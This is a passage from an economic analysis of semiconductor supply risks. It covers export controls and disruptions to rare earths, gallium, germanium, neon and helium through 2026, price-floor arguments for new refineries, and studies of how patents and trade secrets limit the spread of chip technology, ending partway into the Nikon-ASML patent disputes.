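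The effect of subsidies is the hardest to measure. China gave rare-earth exporters tax rebates from 1985, which helped them undercut foreign competitors. Akimitsu refers to two decades of Chinese investment in refining but does not say how much was public money. Even in chipmaking, which economists have studied more closely, Goldberg and colleagues found Chinese support difficult to total because much of it comes from local governments. They estimated it indirectly, as the part of foundries' costs that wages, quality and other factors did not explain. By that measure, Chinese foundries' costs were about 6 per cent lower than Taiwan's, similar to the figures for Japan and South Korea. Taiwan leads the industry yet appeared to subsidise production the least, so production subsidies are a poor explanation of who leads in advanced chips. They may matter more in refining, where producers sell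 nearly identical metal and a small cost difference can decide who gets the order.

### Why new refineries need price guarantees

Once these refineries had closed, high prices alone were not enough to bring them back. Suppose a gallium plant costs $100 million to build, makes 50 tonnes a year and has running costs of $200 a kilogram. To repay its lenders over ten years at 10 per cent interest, it needs another $325 a kilogram, so it breaks even at $525. If an established producer then pushes the price down to $250, the plant will keep running because it still covers its running costs, but its lenders will lose most of their money. Lenders who expect this will refuse to finance the plant even if the current price is $700.

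A price floor solves this problem. If a government guaranteed the plant $525 a kilogram and the market price fell to $250, the government would pay about $14 million a year. The guarantee might also discourage the price cut, because the established producer would lose revenue on its own sales without driving the new plant out. Akimitsu recommends either a floor or a guaranteed buyer for this reason. A new refinery also needs a secure supply of ore or liquor, and the supplier may not invest until the refinery exists. A long-term contract can commit both sides at once.

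The case for such support rests partly on studies, cited by Akimitsu, in which temporary help had lasting effects. Examples include South Korea's promotion of heavy industry and the protection that French cotton spinners gained from the Napoleonic blockade. Those industries could grow far beyond their original size and lower their costs as they grew. Gallium recovery, by contrast, is a small business tied to alumina, and nobody has shown that a few years of support would make a Western plant as cheap as a Chinese one. If support did not close that cost gap, the government would have to keep paying, in effect as insurance against a cut-off. This insurance would be cheap for gallium but would cost more for rare earths, because the plants are larger and new mines can take a decade or more to open.

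### What a higher price does to the cost of a chip

Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show why the price of a mineral is a poor measure of the danger. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. For a large rise, when the maker cannot use less of the input, the increase in cost is:

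θ × (m − 1)

Here m is the new price divided by the old one. If an input accounts for 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost and its price rises tenfold (m = 10), the chip's cost rises by 0.001 × 9 = 0.009, or 0.9 per cent. For a chip that costs $10,000 to make, the cost of the input rises from $10 to $100, adding $90. If the input is unavailable, the maker cannot produce the chip at all.

Chipmakers will therefore pay almost any price for an essential input that makes up a tiny share of a chip's cost. They use nearly as much of it when its price rises, so when supply falls, either other users have to give it up or some chipmakers go without. The low cost has also given chipmakers little reason to look for substitutes or to pay more for a second supplier. If an input accounts for 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost, halving its use saves only 0.05 per cent.

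The result does not hold at every step of the chain. Gallium is a much larger share of costs for a firm that makes gallium arsenide wafers, and a tenfold price rise could ruin the firm if it had already agreed its selling prices. Its customers could then lose their supply because of a price they could easily have afforded. Some users can also reduce their use of a mineral when its price rises. Akimitsu cites an official American estimate that makers of certain magnets would use about 43 per cent less of the heavy rare earths in them if the price doubled.

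The same arithmetic makes stockpiles attractive. A year's supply of an input that makes up 0.1 per cent of a chip's cost ties up only 0.1 per cent of a year's production costs, plus storage. Stockpiling works better for metals such as gallium and germanium, which keep for years, than for photoresist, which deteriorates, or helium, which is hard to store. It cannot protect a chipmaker against losing access to EUV machines, because each one costs hundreds of millions of euros and needs regular parts and service from ASML.

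## Export bans and accidents: what happened when mineral and chemical supplies were cut

Between 2010 and 2026, governments, wars and a hurricane interrupted at least seven supplies that chipmakers use. Economists call such events natural experiments because the cause lies outside the chip market. They can show how far prices rise, how long stocks last and whether buyers find another source. The evidence is incomplete, because demand changes during the interruption and chipmakers seldom disclose their stocks. No chipmaker is publicly known to have shut a fab for lack of material in any of the seven cases, but a firm that made fewer chips would have had little reason to announce it.

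### Four earlier cases, 2010–2024

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the year by about 40 per cent. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with two Japanese coastguard vessels, and Japanese importers reported that their rare-earth shipments had stopped. China denied imposing an embargo, and deliveries resumed within about two months. Outside China, the prices of several rare earths rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011, then fell most of the way back by the end of 2012. Glass polishers and magnet makers had learned to use less of these materials, and smugglers had kept exporting them. Demand fell so far that Chinese exporters left part of their quota unused.

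After the price fell, one new supplier, the Australian miner Lynas, which had a refinery in Malaysia, survived with $250 million from a Japanese trading house and a Japanese state agency. Another, Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, went bankrupt in 2015. China abolished its quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (the basis of hydrofluoric acid) and a polymer film for displays. Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero that August. Samsung and SK hynix used their stocks and turned to South Korean firms that had learned to purify the acid to the standard fabs need. In 2020 the value of South Korea's imports of Japanese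 hydrogen fluoride was still more than 80 per cent lower than in 2018. Photoresist was harder to replace, and the main alternative source was a Belgian plant part-owned by a Japanese resist maker. Japan licensed the first photoresist shipment after about five weeks. It lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 stopped production at two firms, in Mariupol and Odesa, that purified about half of the world's neon for DUV lasers. Spot prices rose severalfold, and in China more than tenfold at their peak. Fabs kept running because chipmakers had built up stocks and laser makers had reduced gas use after prices rose in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. Chinese and South Korean producers then expanded, and prices fell during 2023.

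Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine, North Carolina, in late September 2024 and halted production at both companies that mine high-purity quartz there. The storm damaged roads and power lines more than the mines, and production restarted within weeks. Crucible makers had enough quartz in stock to cover the gap. The quartz is sold under private contracts, so nobody outside the trade knows how its price changed. The case is a poor guide to a longer stoppage, because a few months' stock will cover a few weeks' interruption however hard the material is to replace.

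### Helium in 2026

The helium shortage has lasted much longer. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz early in 2026, during its war with Israel and the United States, cutting off Qatar's helium exports. By November about 30 per cent of world supply was still missing, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Iranian strikes had also damaged Qatari infrastructure, as St. John (2026) reports in *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, so reopening the strait may not restore all of the lost supply.

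Other governments then made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia introduced temporary export controls in April, and China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the Chinese ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the Middle East supply to recover soon.

Taiwan was the most exposed of the large buyers. Qatar supplied nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). This dependence grew while governments were talking most about diversifying supplies. By July 2026 Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to customs data in Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South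 Korea and Japan* (2026). The switch kept fabs supplied but replaced one dominant supplier with another, a concern raised in Wang's *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (2026).

The effect on chip production seems to have been small. SK hynix said in March that there was almost no chance it would be affected. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, buys from three suppliers, and one of them restricted deliveries. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

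One likely reason is that chipmakers can outbid most other users, since helium is a tiny part of a chip's cost. In the United States, a category that includes chips and fibre optics accounts for 17 per cent of helium consumption. If the proportion is similar elsewhere, the remaining 70 per cent of world supply is about four times what those industries need, and the shortage falls mainly on users who can afford less.

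The United States is the largest helium producer, and the Geological Survey had dropped helium from its list of critical minerals because domestic supply looked secure. That reasoning left out the Taiwanese fabs that make most advanced chips for American firms. The federal government finished selling its helium system in 2024. In October 2026 the Department of Energy classed helium as a critical material, which gives producers more access to federal finance.

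### China's controls and where they stand

Gallium and germanium provide the longest record of a deliberate restriction. China announced export licensing for both metals on 3 July 2023 and began enforcing it on 1 August, according to the US International Trade Commission. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* interprets the licensing as a warning that China could hurt American supply chains without disrupting the wider world economy.

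In December 2024, after the United States tightened its controls on chip technology, China imposed further export controls through Announcement No. 46. The first clause bans exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. The second bars sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States in principle, and requires stricter checks on graphite. In November 2025, China suspended the second clause for one year. On 24 November 2026, it extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027, as Wang (2026) reports in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*. The military-use ban remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

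The rare-earth controls followed a separate timetable. China required export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, and greatly widened the controls in October. After the two countries' presidents met in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

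| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences to export gallium and germanium to any country | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports for American military use | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Stricter checks on graphite for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
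| Licences to export seven rare earths | April 2025 | Not covered by the suspension |
| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

An American civilian buyer can obtain Chinese gallium only if the exporter gets a licence. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund interprets the latest extension as a pause in the restrictions aimed at the United States that leaves the rest of the control system intact (quoted in Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

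### What happened to gallium and germanium

The American figures below come from Schnebele and Tolcin, except for net germanium imports, which are calculated from Tolcin's data as imports of metal and dioxide minus exports. The 2025 figures are estimates.

| United States | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports (kg) | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium consumption (kg) | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
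| Gallium import price ($/kg) | 432 | 365 | 439 | 580 |
| Germanium metal imports (kg) | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Net germanium imports (kg) | 22,300 | 29,900 | 22,900 | 17,000 |
| European germanium metal price ($/kg) | 1,294 | 1,392 | 1,991 | 4,100 |

American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, even though China banned gallium sales to the United States for most of the year. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium that year for all their customers, so at least 16,000 kilograms of American imports must have come from existing stocks, recycled scrap or Chinese metal that passed through other countries. The trade statistics don't show how much came from each source. Consumption and consumers' stocks barely changed, so some of the extra metal probably went to traders or government stockpiles.

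American imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. China's export controls can directly explain little of this fall, because China supplied under 5 per cent of those imports before the licensing began, according to Kumar and Kotasthane (2026) in *Lessons from China’s Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*. But wafer makers in other countries also need Chinese gallium, so the controls may have reduced their output.

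Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that the controls raised prices without giving China lasting leverage, because American consumption held up. Their case is good for gallium but weaker for germanium. The US government publishes no recent figures for germanium consumption, so they infer it from trade, recycling and stocks. Net imports of germanium fell by a quarter from 2024 to 2025, to their lowest in five years. Companies may have drawn on metal they bought in 2023, when imports were unusually high. But in an April 2025 survey cited by S&P Global, American manufacturers reported acute shortages of critical minerals, particularly germanium.

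China's export licensing also affected countries not covered by its bans. China exported 7,520 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2025, about a fifth of the amount in the same months of 2023. In 2026 it sent no gallium to Japan for four months before resuming exports, according to Nurmamat (2026) in *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*. Japan supplied 22 per cent of American gallium metal imports from 2021 to 2024, so restricting sales to Japan can also cut off gallium that would reach the United States indirectly.

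By September 2026 both metals cost nine to ten times as much outside China as when the licensing began, according to 观察者网's *价格涨近10倍，西方折腾三年还绕不开中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The summary attributes part of the pressure on prices to growing demand from AI, fibre networks and infrared imaging. Average American import prices for gallium rose much less up to 2025, probably because they include older contracts and don't cover the 2026 increases.

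### What the Geological Survey predicted

Shortly before the December 2024 ban, the US Geological Survey published a model of what a cut-off would cost the United States. Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, assumed that China stopped all net exports to every country for a year. They first estimated the new price and quantity outside China. Demand follows this rule:

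Q′ / Q = (P′ / P)^ε

Q and P are the quantity and price before the cut-off, Q′ and P′ are those after it, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. The estimate of ε for gallium is −0.53. If the price rises to 2.6 times its old level, buyers use 2.6^(−0.53) ≈ 0.6 times as much, or 40 per cent less. Demand for germanium responds even less, with an elasticity of −0.245.

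They then fed the shortage into a table of how 405 American industries buy from one another. The model looks for the pattern of production that stays as close as possible to the old one by minimising:

Σ(z′ − z)² + Σ(y′ − y)² + Σ(v′ − v)²

z stands for sales between industries, y for sales to final users and v for value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys. The primes again mark values after the cut-off. Industries cannot use more gallium or germanium than is available, or produce beyond their capacity.

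In the model, cutting off gallium would cost $3.1 billion (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion), and cutting off germanium would cost $0.4 billion. Cutting off both would cost $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion). The gallium loss is about 0.013 per cent of American GDP, and nearly half of it falls on the semiconductor industry. Higher prices cause only 6 per cent of the gallium loss. The rest comes from products that firms cannot make, which supports the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* that losing an input matters more than paying extra for it.

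These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The United States gets the same share of the remaining supply as before.
- Owners of stocks sell them, which would make up for losing as much as 58 per cent of China's germanium exports.
- Idle plants outside China respond to the higher price.
- Different forms of each metal can replace one another.
- Firms that use the metals directly absorb the whole price increase.

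The model also leaves out electronics that foreign factories could no longer make and sell to Americans. This is a serious omission for AI hardware, because foundries in Asia make most of it.

| | Model: no Chinese exports for a year | Observed, 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price | 2.6 times as high | American import price 1.3 times as high |
| Gallium quantity | 40% lower outside China | American consumption 2% higher |
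| Germanium price | 26% higher | European price 106% higher |
| Germanium quantity | 5.5% lower outside China | American net imports 26% lower |

The comparison does not test the full scenario because China banned sales to only one country and kept licensing some exports to others. This explains why the United States avoided the predicted gallium shortage. Consumption did not fall, so most of the predicted gallium loss probably did not occur either, although a loss that small would not show up in national statistics.

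The germanium result is harder to reconcile with the model, because a milder restriction produced a much larger price increase. One probable reason is the assumption that stocks would add to supply. Many Western companies responded to the controls by hoarding metal, which added to demand. The assumption about idle gallium plants also looks too optimistic. At the modelled price, extra production would equal almost half of the rest of the world's previous consumption, but Schnebele estimates that Japan and Russia produced no more in 2025 than in 2024. The model may therefore understate the damage from a complete cut-off.

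### New refineries, and how much they produce

Three years of high prices have led companies and governments to announce many projects, but these have produced little metal so far. Schnebele lists new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The American government awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste, with initial development in Texas. In April 2026 the United States and Australia committed more than $3.5 billion to a group of mineral projects that includes both metals.

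S&P Global estimates current gallium supply outside China at about 5 tonnes a year, according to 观察者网. That is less than Schnebele attributes to the older Japanese and Russian plants alone, so none of the new projects can have been producing much by September 2026. S&P expected capacity to reach about 20 tonnes by the end of the year, 678 tonnes short of demand outside China. Chinese exports, stocks and recycling fill most of that gap, so it measures dependence rather than a 678-tonne shortage.

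If eight announced projects succeed, supply outside China could reach 386 tonnes in 2030. S&P also expects demand to grow by 12 per cent a year, which would take demand outside China from 698 tonnes to about 1,100. The new plants would cover roughly 35 per cent of that demand.

Germanium has more existing supply outside China. A state-owned company in the Democratic Republic of the Congo recovers germanium from old smelter slag and shipped its first concentrate to Umicore, a Belgian refiner, in 2024. S&P puts germanium metal output outside China at about 31 tonnes in 2026, 177 tonnes less than demand. Projects in Canada, South Korea and the United States could raise refining capacity to 126 tonnes by 2030, about 48 per cent of expected demand.

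A high germanium price is not enough to secure supply, because germanium is a by-product of zinc and its availability depends on zinc production, just as gallium's depends on alumina production. The owner of the zinc smelter at Clarksville, Tennessee, proposed a $150 million plant that it said could supply up to 80 per cent of American gallium and germanium consumption. But a mine that supplied the smelter with germanium-bearing zinc ore suspended operations in November 2023, three months after China's licensing began, because zinc prices were low.

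Jack Bedder of the consultancy Project Blue thinks other countries could greatly reduce their dependence within five years, but ending it is much less realistic, because new Western plants will struggle to match Chinese costs. Users cannot easily avoid the metals either. An executive at Edmund Optics, an American lens maker, said replacing germanium means redesigning the product.

### Do export bans give a state leverage?

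Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that economic networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, and that a state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and institutions capable of using that authority. The state can then deny rivals access (the chokepoint effect) or collect information from what passes through (the panopticon effect). Their main examples were American control over international payments and internet traffic.

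China's mineral controls meet both conditions because the refineries are on Chinese territory and the commerce ministry decides who may export. Licensing also gives the ministry some of the second kind of power, because exporters have to say who will use the metal.

Critics reply that a country loses leverage when it cuts off supplies, because customers learn that they need another supplier and the higher price helps to pay for one. The clearest example is South Korea's switch to domestic hydrogen fluoride. Japan restricted sales for less than four years and lost most of a market that it had dominated. The 2010 rare-earth episode only partly supports the critics' argument, since Lynas needed Japanese public money to survive and Molycorp failed.

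Gallium fits the reply less well, because replacement production has hardly begun even though prices have risen far more than most investors could have hoped for. China can also resume exports whenever it likes, and each short suspension of its ban maintains the risk of a price collapse, which deters lenders.

Kumar and Kotasthane rely most on consumption, but this measure can also miss successful pressure. If a government makes concessions to avoid a shortage, consumption doesn't fall. The rare-earth controls of 2025 may be such a case. Their effects appeared quickly outside the chip industry. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that May for lack of magnets, and by November the European price of yttrium oxide was more than 40 times its January level. In the truce that followed, the United States suspended for a year a new rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least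 half owned by blacklisted firms. The same negotiations covered tariffs and other disputes, so nobody can say how much the mineral controls contributed to that concession. But the timing supports Farrell and Newman more than the gallium trade figures do.

How long the leverage lasts depends on what keeps other producers out. Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish a supplier that dominates because it is cheap from one that can do something others cannot. Gallium is an example of the first kind, since other countries know how to recover it and could do so if a government covered the difference in cost. Kumar and Kotasthane cite advanced lithography machines as an example of the second, where an export control can be more effective because money alone will not produce a substitute.

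## Surveys and patent studies: how far intellectual property slows the spread of chip technology

A company that wants to make EUV machines or advanced chips cannot simply buy the know-how, because its competitors hold much of it, partly in patents and partly as secrets and engineers' experience. How much a change in the law could achieve depends partly on how much of this know-how is patented, because a court can cancel a patent but cannot transfer engineers' skill to another firm.

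### Why firms patent machines and hide recipes

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. Once granted, the patent binds even someone who later invents the same thing independently. A trade secret stays unpublished, but the law does not protect it against a competitor who discovers the method independently or learns it by taking apart a legally bought product.

Secrecy suits process recipes because their details, which for an etching step might include gas flows, temperatures and timings, stay inside the fab. A competitor can slice open a finished chip and measure its layers, but cannot work out most of the settings that produced them. A patent would disclose the recipe, and the owner would struggle to enforce the patent without seeing inside the competitor's fab. Many recipes are also valuable for only a few years, and competitors could read the patent application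 within that time.

A machine is harder to keep secret than a process, because it stands in customers' fabs and technicians open it for repairs. An owner who patents a visible mechanism therefore gives up little secrecy and can check competitors' machines for copying. But much of what makes an EUV machine work is the process used to make its parts, and inspecting a finished mirror doesn't reveal how ZEISS polished and measured it.

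### What research managers said

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 American research managers in 130 lines of business how well different methods protected new processes and products. The managers answered for their industry as a whole, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Method | New processes | New products |
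|---|---|---|
| Patents, all industries | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents, semiconductors only | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Secrecy, all industries | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time, all industries | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve, all industries | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service, all industries | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Lead time is the advantage of reaching the market first. The semiconductor scores for patents each have a standard error of 0.4, so they are too close to the average to show that the industry was unusual. But at least half of the semiconductor managers rated some other method above patents for both processes and products.

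Patents scored highest in chemicals and drugs. Levin and colleagues suggest that a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but has much more difficulty deciding whether parts of two complex machines work in substantially the same way. If so, patents should protect a new photoresist better than a new wafer stage.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial research laboratories. Each laboratory estimated the share of its innovations for which each method of protection had been effective. The 18 semiconductor laboratories rated secrecy effective for about 60 per cent of their product innovations, lead time for a little over half and patents for about a quarter.

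The ratings are imprecise, since one manager may give a 5 where another would give a 3. A bigger problem is that both surveys asked established companies how well they could protect their own inventions. The earlier survey also excluded firms without publicly traded shares, which left out most start-ups. A company may find each of its patents a weak defence even if the industry's patents together are a serious obstacle to a newcomer.

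### Why chip firms patented more anyway

American chip firms took out far more patents in the years between the two surveys, even though their managers considered patents of little value. Patents per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, doubled from about 0.3 in 1982 to 0.6 in 1992. The ratio hardly changed in manufacturing as a whole.

Hall and Ziedonis (2001), in *The patent paradox revisited*, looked for the reason in interviews with seven chip firms and the patents of 95 firms from 1979 to 1995. Their statistical model is:

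E[p | X] = exp(Xβ + γ)

Here p is the number of successful patent applications a firm makes in a year, X is its research spending, size and other characteristics, and β measures the effect of each. γ is the effect of the year, which is the same for every firm. If γ rises by 0.69 between two years, firms with the same characteristics are patenting twice as much, because e^0.69 ≈ 2. The model therefore separates changes in firms' behaviour from changes in the mix of firms. Hall and Ziedonis found that the changing mix explained almost none of the increase in patenting.

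They attribute most of it to a change in the law. In 1982 the United States created a single appeal court for patent cases, which favoured patent owners more than earlier courts had. Manufacturers began to fear that a judge would order them to stop production. They had a lot to lose, because the cost of an advanced fab rose from about $100 million in the early 1980s to over $1 billion by the mid-1990s, while its useful life fell from ten years to little more than five.

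The manufacturers responded by patenting inventions they had not bothered to patent before. One raised its applications from around 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996, while its research budget stayed fairly stable. The new court affected every American firm at once, so the timing alone does not prove that it caused the surge. Better evidence is that the increase was largest among firms with the most money tied up in plant. The sample leaves out IBM, Motorola and all foreign firms, which held many of the patents that worried the firms in the sample.

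### Cross-licensing and the newcomer's bill

A chip can use hundreds or thousands of patentable ideas, and many belong to other companies. Suppose competitors hold 500 relevant patents, and a new fab has an independent 1 per cent chance of infringing each one. The chance that it infringes at least one is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99, or 99 per cent

A manufacturer can hardly avoid infringement by checking patents one at a time. Established firms therefore cross-license. Each lets the other use its whole portfolio, and the firm with the weaker portfolio pays the difference. Neither firm wants to sue, because the other could sue back. Some negotiators just count patents because their value is so hard to judge, according to Hall and Ziedonis, and this gives firms a reason to patent trivial inventions.

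A new chip firm has no patents to trade for licences. Levin and colleagues note that established firms rarely licensed an entrant until it had a significant position in the market, and that a prudent entrant built up its own patents to force them to negotiate. Otherwise it had to pay. Hall and Ziedonis quote an industry executive's 1998 estimate that a new manufacturer would need $100 million to $200 million for licences to basic manufacturing principles. That is 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion fab. The licences would transfer no useful technology and would only protect the manufacturer from being sued.

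That is one executive's estimate, and a similar sum would be about 1 per cent of the cost of a $20 billion fab now. Licence fees have probably risen too, but they would have to rise enormously to become the main expense. The greater danger is that the owner of a necessary patent will refuse to license it at any price.

Stronger patents also helped some newcomers. After 1982, more firms that design chips but own no fab, such as NVIDIA, entered the American industry. They told Hall and Ziedonis that patents helped them raise venture capital and defend small markets. These firms have no fab that a court could shut down, so they gain more from patents and risk less than new manufacturers do.

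### What happened when Bell's patents became free

The best evidence on whether patents hold back other inventors comes from an American antitrust case. In 1949 the government sued the Bell System, the telephone monopoly whose laboratories had invented the transistor. In a 1956 settlement, known as a consent decree, Bell agreed to license all its existing patents without charge and to stay out of businesses other than telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all American patents then in force.

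Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared Bell's patents with similar patents belonging to other companies. They matched patents by year of publication, field of technology and number of earlier citations. A new patent cites older ones that it builds on, so they used citations from other companies to measure later invention. The effect of the decree is:

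(B₂ − B₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

B₁ and B₂ are the average citations to Bell's patents before and after the decree, and C₁ and C₂ are the same averages for the matched patents. Subtracting C₂ − C₁ from B₂ − B₁ removes any change that would have happened without the decree, provided the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

In the working paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) put the increase in citations at 17 per cent over the first five years. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for large, old companies. This fits the idea that patents hinder newcomers most, because large firms could already negotiate licences. Results in other research they cite range from no effect for gene patents to a 50 per cent increase after courts invalidated disputed patents.

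Telecommunications equipment showed no increase, although 42 per cent of the patents were in that field. Bell's telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory, so a competitor had almost no customers even with free access to the technology. A newcomer in EUV would face a comparable problem even without patents, since it would need optics suppliers not tied to ASML and chipmakers willing to risk an untried machine.

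### The transistor came with lessons

Bell had started licensing its transistor patents in 1952, four years before the decree, to any company that paid a $25,000 advance against royalties. It also ran a nine-day course in which its engineers explained to more than 100 people from almost 40 companies how to make the devices. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, used the same matching method and found that citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 per cent.

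This is eight times the effect that the 1956 decree had on Bell's patents in general. Part of the gap must reflect the transistor's importance, which no other patent closely matches. Bell's courses may explain some of the rest. Companies that attended had the largest increase in follow-on inventions relative to their usual patenting, but companies that did not attend accounted for most of the total increase.

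The response of the companies that stayed away suggests that permission to use the patents mattered in itself. It does not prove that permission was enough, because Bell also published the course material in books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". Nagler and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the teaching. They do show that the royalty mattered little once access was open, since citations did not rise further when the 1956 decree cut it to zero.

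Bell wanted other companies to succeed with the transistor, partly to placate the government and partly to learn from their improvements. A company ordered to help a competitor would have no such motive. A court can check that a company has licensed a list of patents, but it would find it much harder to check that ASML or TSMC had handed over every useful setting or lent its best engineers. We can therefore learn little from the Bell results about unpatented know-how, except that inventors made rapid progress when its owner chose to teach it.

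### What counts of EUV patents miss

Patent counts, which analysts often use to show who leads in a technology, can be badly misleading for EUV. The Korean Intellectual Property Office reported in 2020 that, of the EUV applications it had received over the previous decade, ZEISS had filed 18 per cent, Samsung 15 per cent and ASML 11 per cent. Samsung ranks above ASML, which supplies its EUV machines, because the count includes masks and manufacturing processes as well as machines, and because companies file most heavily at home. Korean applicants made 40 of the 50 EUV applications that the office received in 2019.

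A total also gives a basic invention the same weight as a minor variation, and may count one invention several times if its owner files in several countries. Totals for recent years look low because applications stay unpublished for 18 months. Some patents have little to do with competition. Managers told Levin and colleagues that firms also used patents to measure the performance of research staff. No count includes trade secrets, so a company that keeps its best work secret appears weaker than one that patents it.

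A patent is valid only in the country that granted it. A Dutch or American patent does not stop a Chinese company from building a machine in China and selling it to a Chinese fab. Only a Chinese patent can do that, and its owner would have to enforce it in a Chinese court. The company would face foreign patents if it exported the machine. Chips can be affected too, because American law treats importing a product made by a US-patented process as infringement. Whether patents block a particular entrant therefore depends on which ones are in force where it plans to manufacture and sell.

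Patents also expire. The American EUV consortium closed in 2004, and patents its laboratories had applied for by then have normally expired. Anyone may now use those inventions, although later improvements to the light source and optics are still protected.

### Legal exclusion or missing know-how?

The Bell decree is the main evidence that patents slow the spread of technology. Inventors, especially small ones, built more on Bell's technology once they no longer needed permission, so the patents had been holding them back. The surveys could miss this effect because, as Hall and Ziedonis point out, a newcomer faces all of the industry's patents at once and has none to offer in exchange. A company that wanted to sell lithography machines worldwide would have this problem with ASML's patents.

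Managers in the semiconductor industry have twice ranked patents among their weakest protections, which supports the view that a lack of know-how holds back entrants. Bell's experience also supports this view, since Bell invented the transistor and thought its licensees needed a course in how to make one. No second commercial supplier of EUV machines has emerged since the early EUV patents expired, though the cost of development would discourage entry even if every patent were free to use.

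No study has measured how much patents and undisclosed knowledge each contribute to the barrier, and the balance depends on who is trying to enter and where. For a new foundry, undisclosed process knowledge is probably the larger obstacle, because competitors will usually sell a patent licence but not their recipes. Patents matter more to a machine maker that needs customers in the United States, Europe, Taiwan and South Korea, and much less to a Chinese one that supplies only Chinese fabs with its government's support. Cancelling every EUV patent would remove the risk of a patent lawsuit for both machine makers, but they would still have to learn how to polish the mirrors and keep the light source running.

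## Court cases, licences and software cut-offs: how firms and states withhold chip know-how

A patent or a trade secret keeps competitors out only if its owner can enforce it. In most of the disputes described here, the owner won or received money. But a judgment rarely took the technology away from a firm that operated beyond the court's reach. In at least one case, a government did more to hinder such a firm by cutting off machines it still needed.

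### Nikon against ASML and Zeiss

Nikon has twice brought claims against ASML over lithography patents. In 2001 it complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports of infringing products. ASML and Zeiss settled in 2004 by paying Nikon $145 million, and the two sides licensed each other's patents. Part of that licence ended in 2009, and an agreement not to sue over the same patents ended in 2014.

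In April 2017 Nikon sued ASML and Zeiss in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, arguing that ASML's immersion machines used its patents without permission. ASML and Zeiss countersued over patents on chip equipment and digital cameras, a market where Nikon had a large business. The companies settled in early 2019. ASML and Zeiss paid Nikon €150 million, and each side agreed to pay the other 0.8 per cent of its sales of immersion machines for ten years, which comes to €400,000 on a machine priced at €50 million.

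The dispute did not interrupt ASML's deliveries. Nikon's patents earned it money from ASML, which had taken most of Nikon's market, and the settlement also let Nikon use ASML's patents. Nikon still remained a minor supplier of immersion machines, so a lack of access to ASML's patents was not what held it back.

### Engineers who took secrets to a competitor

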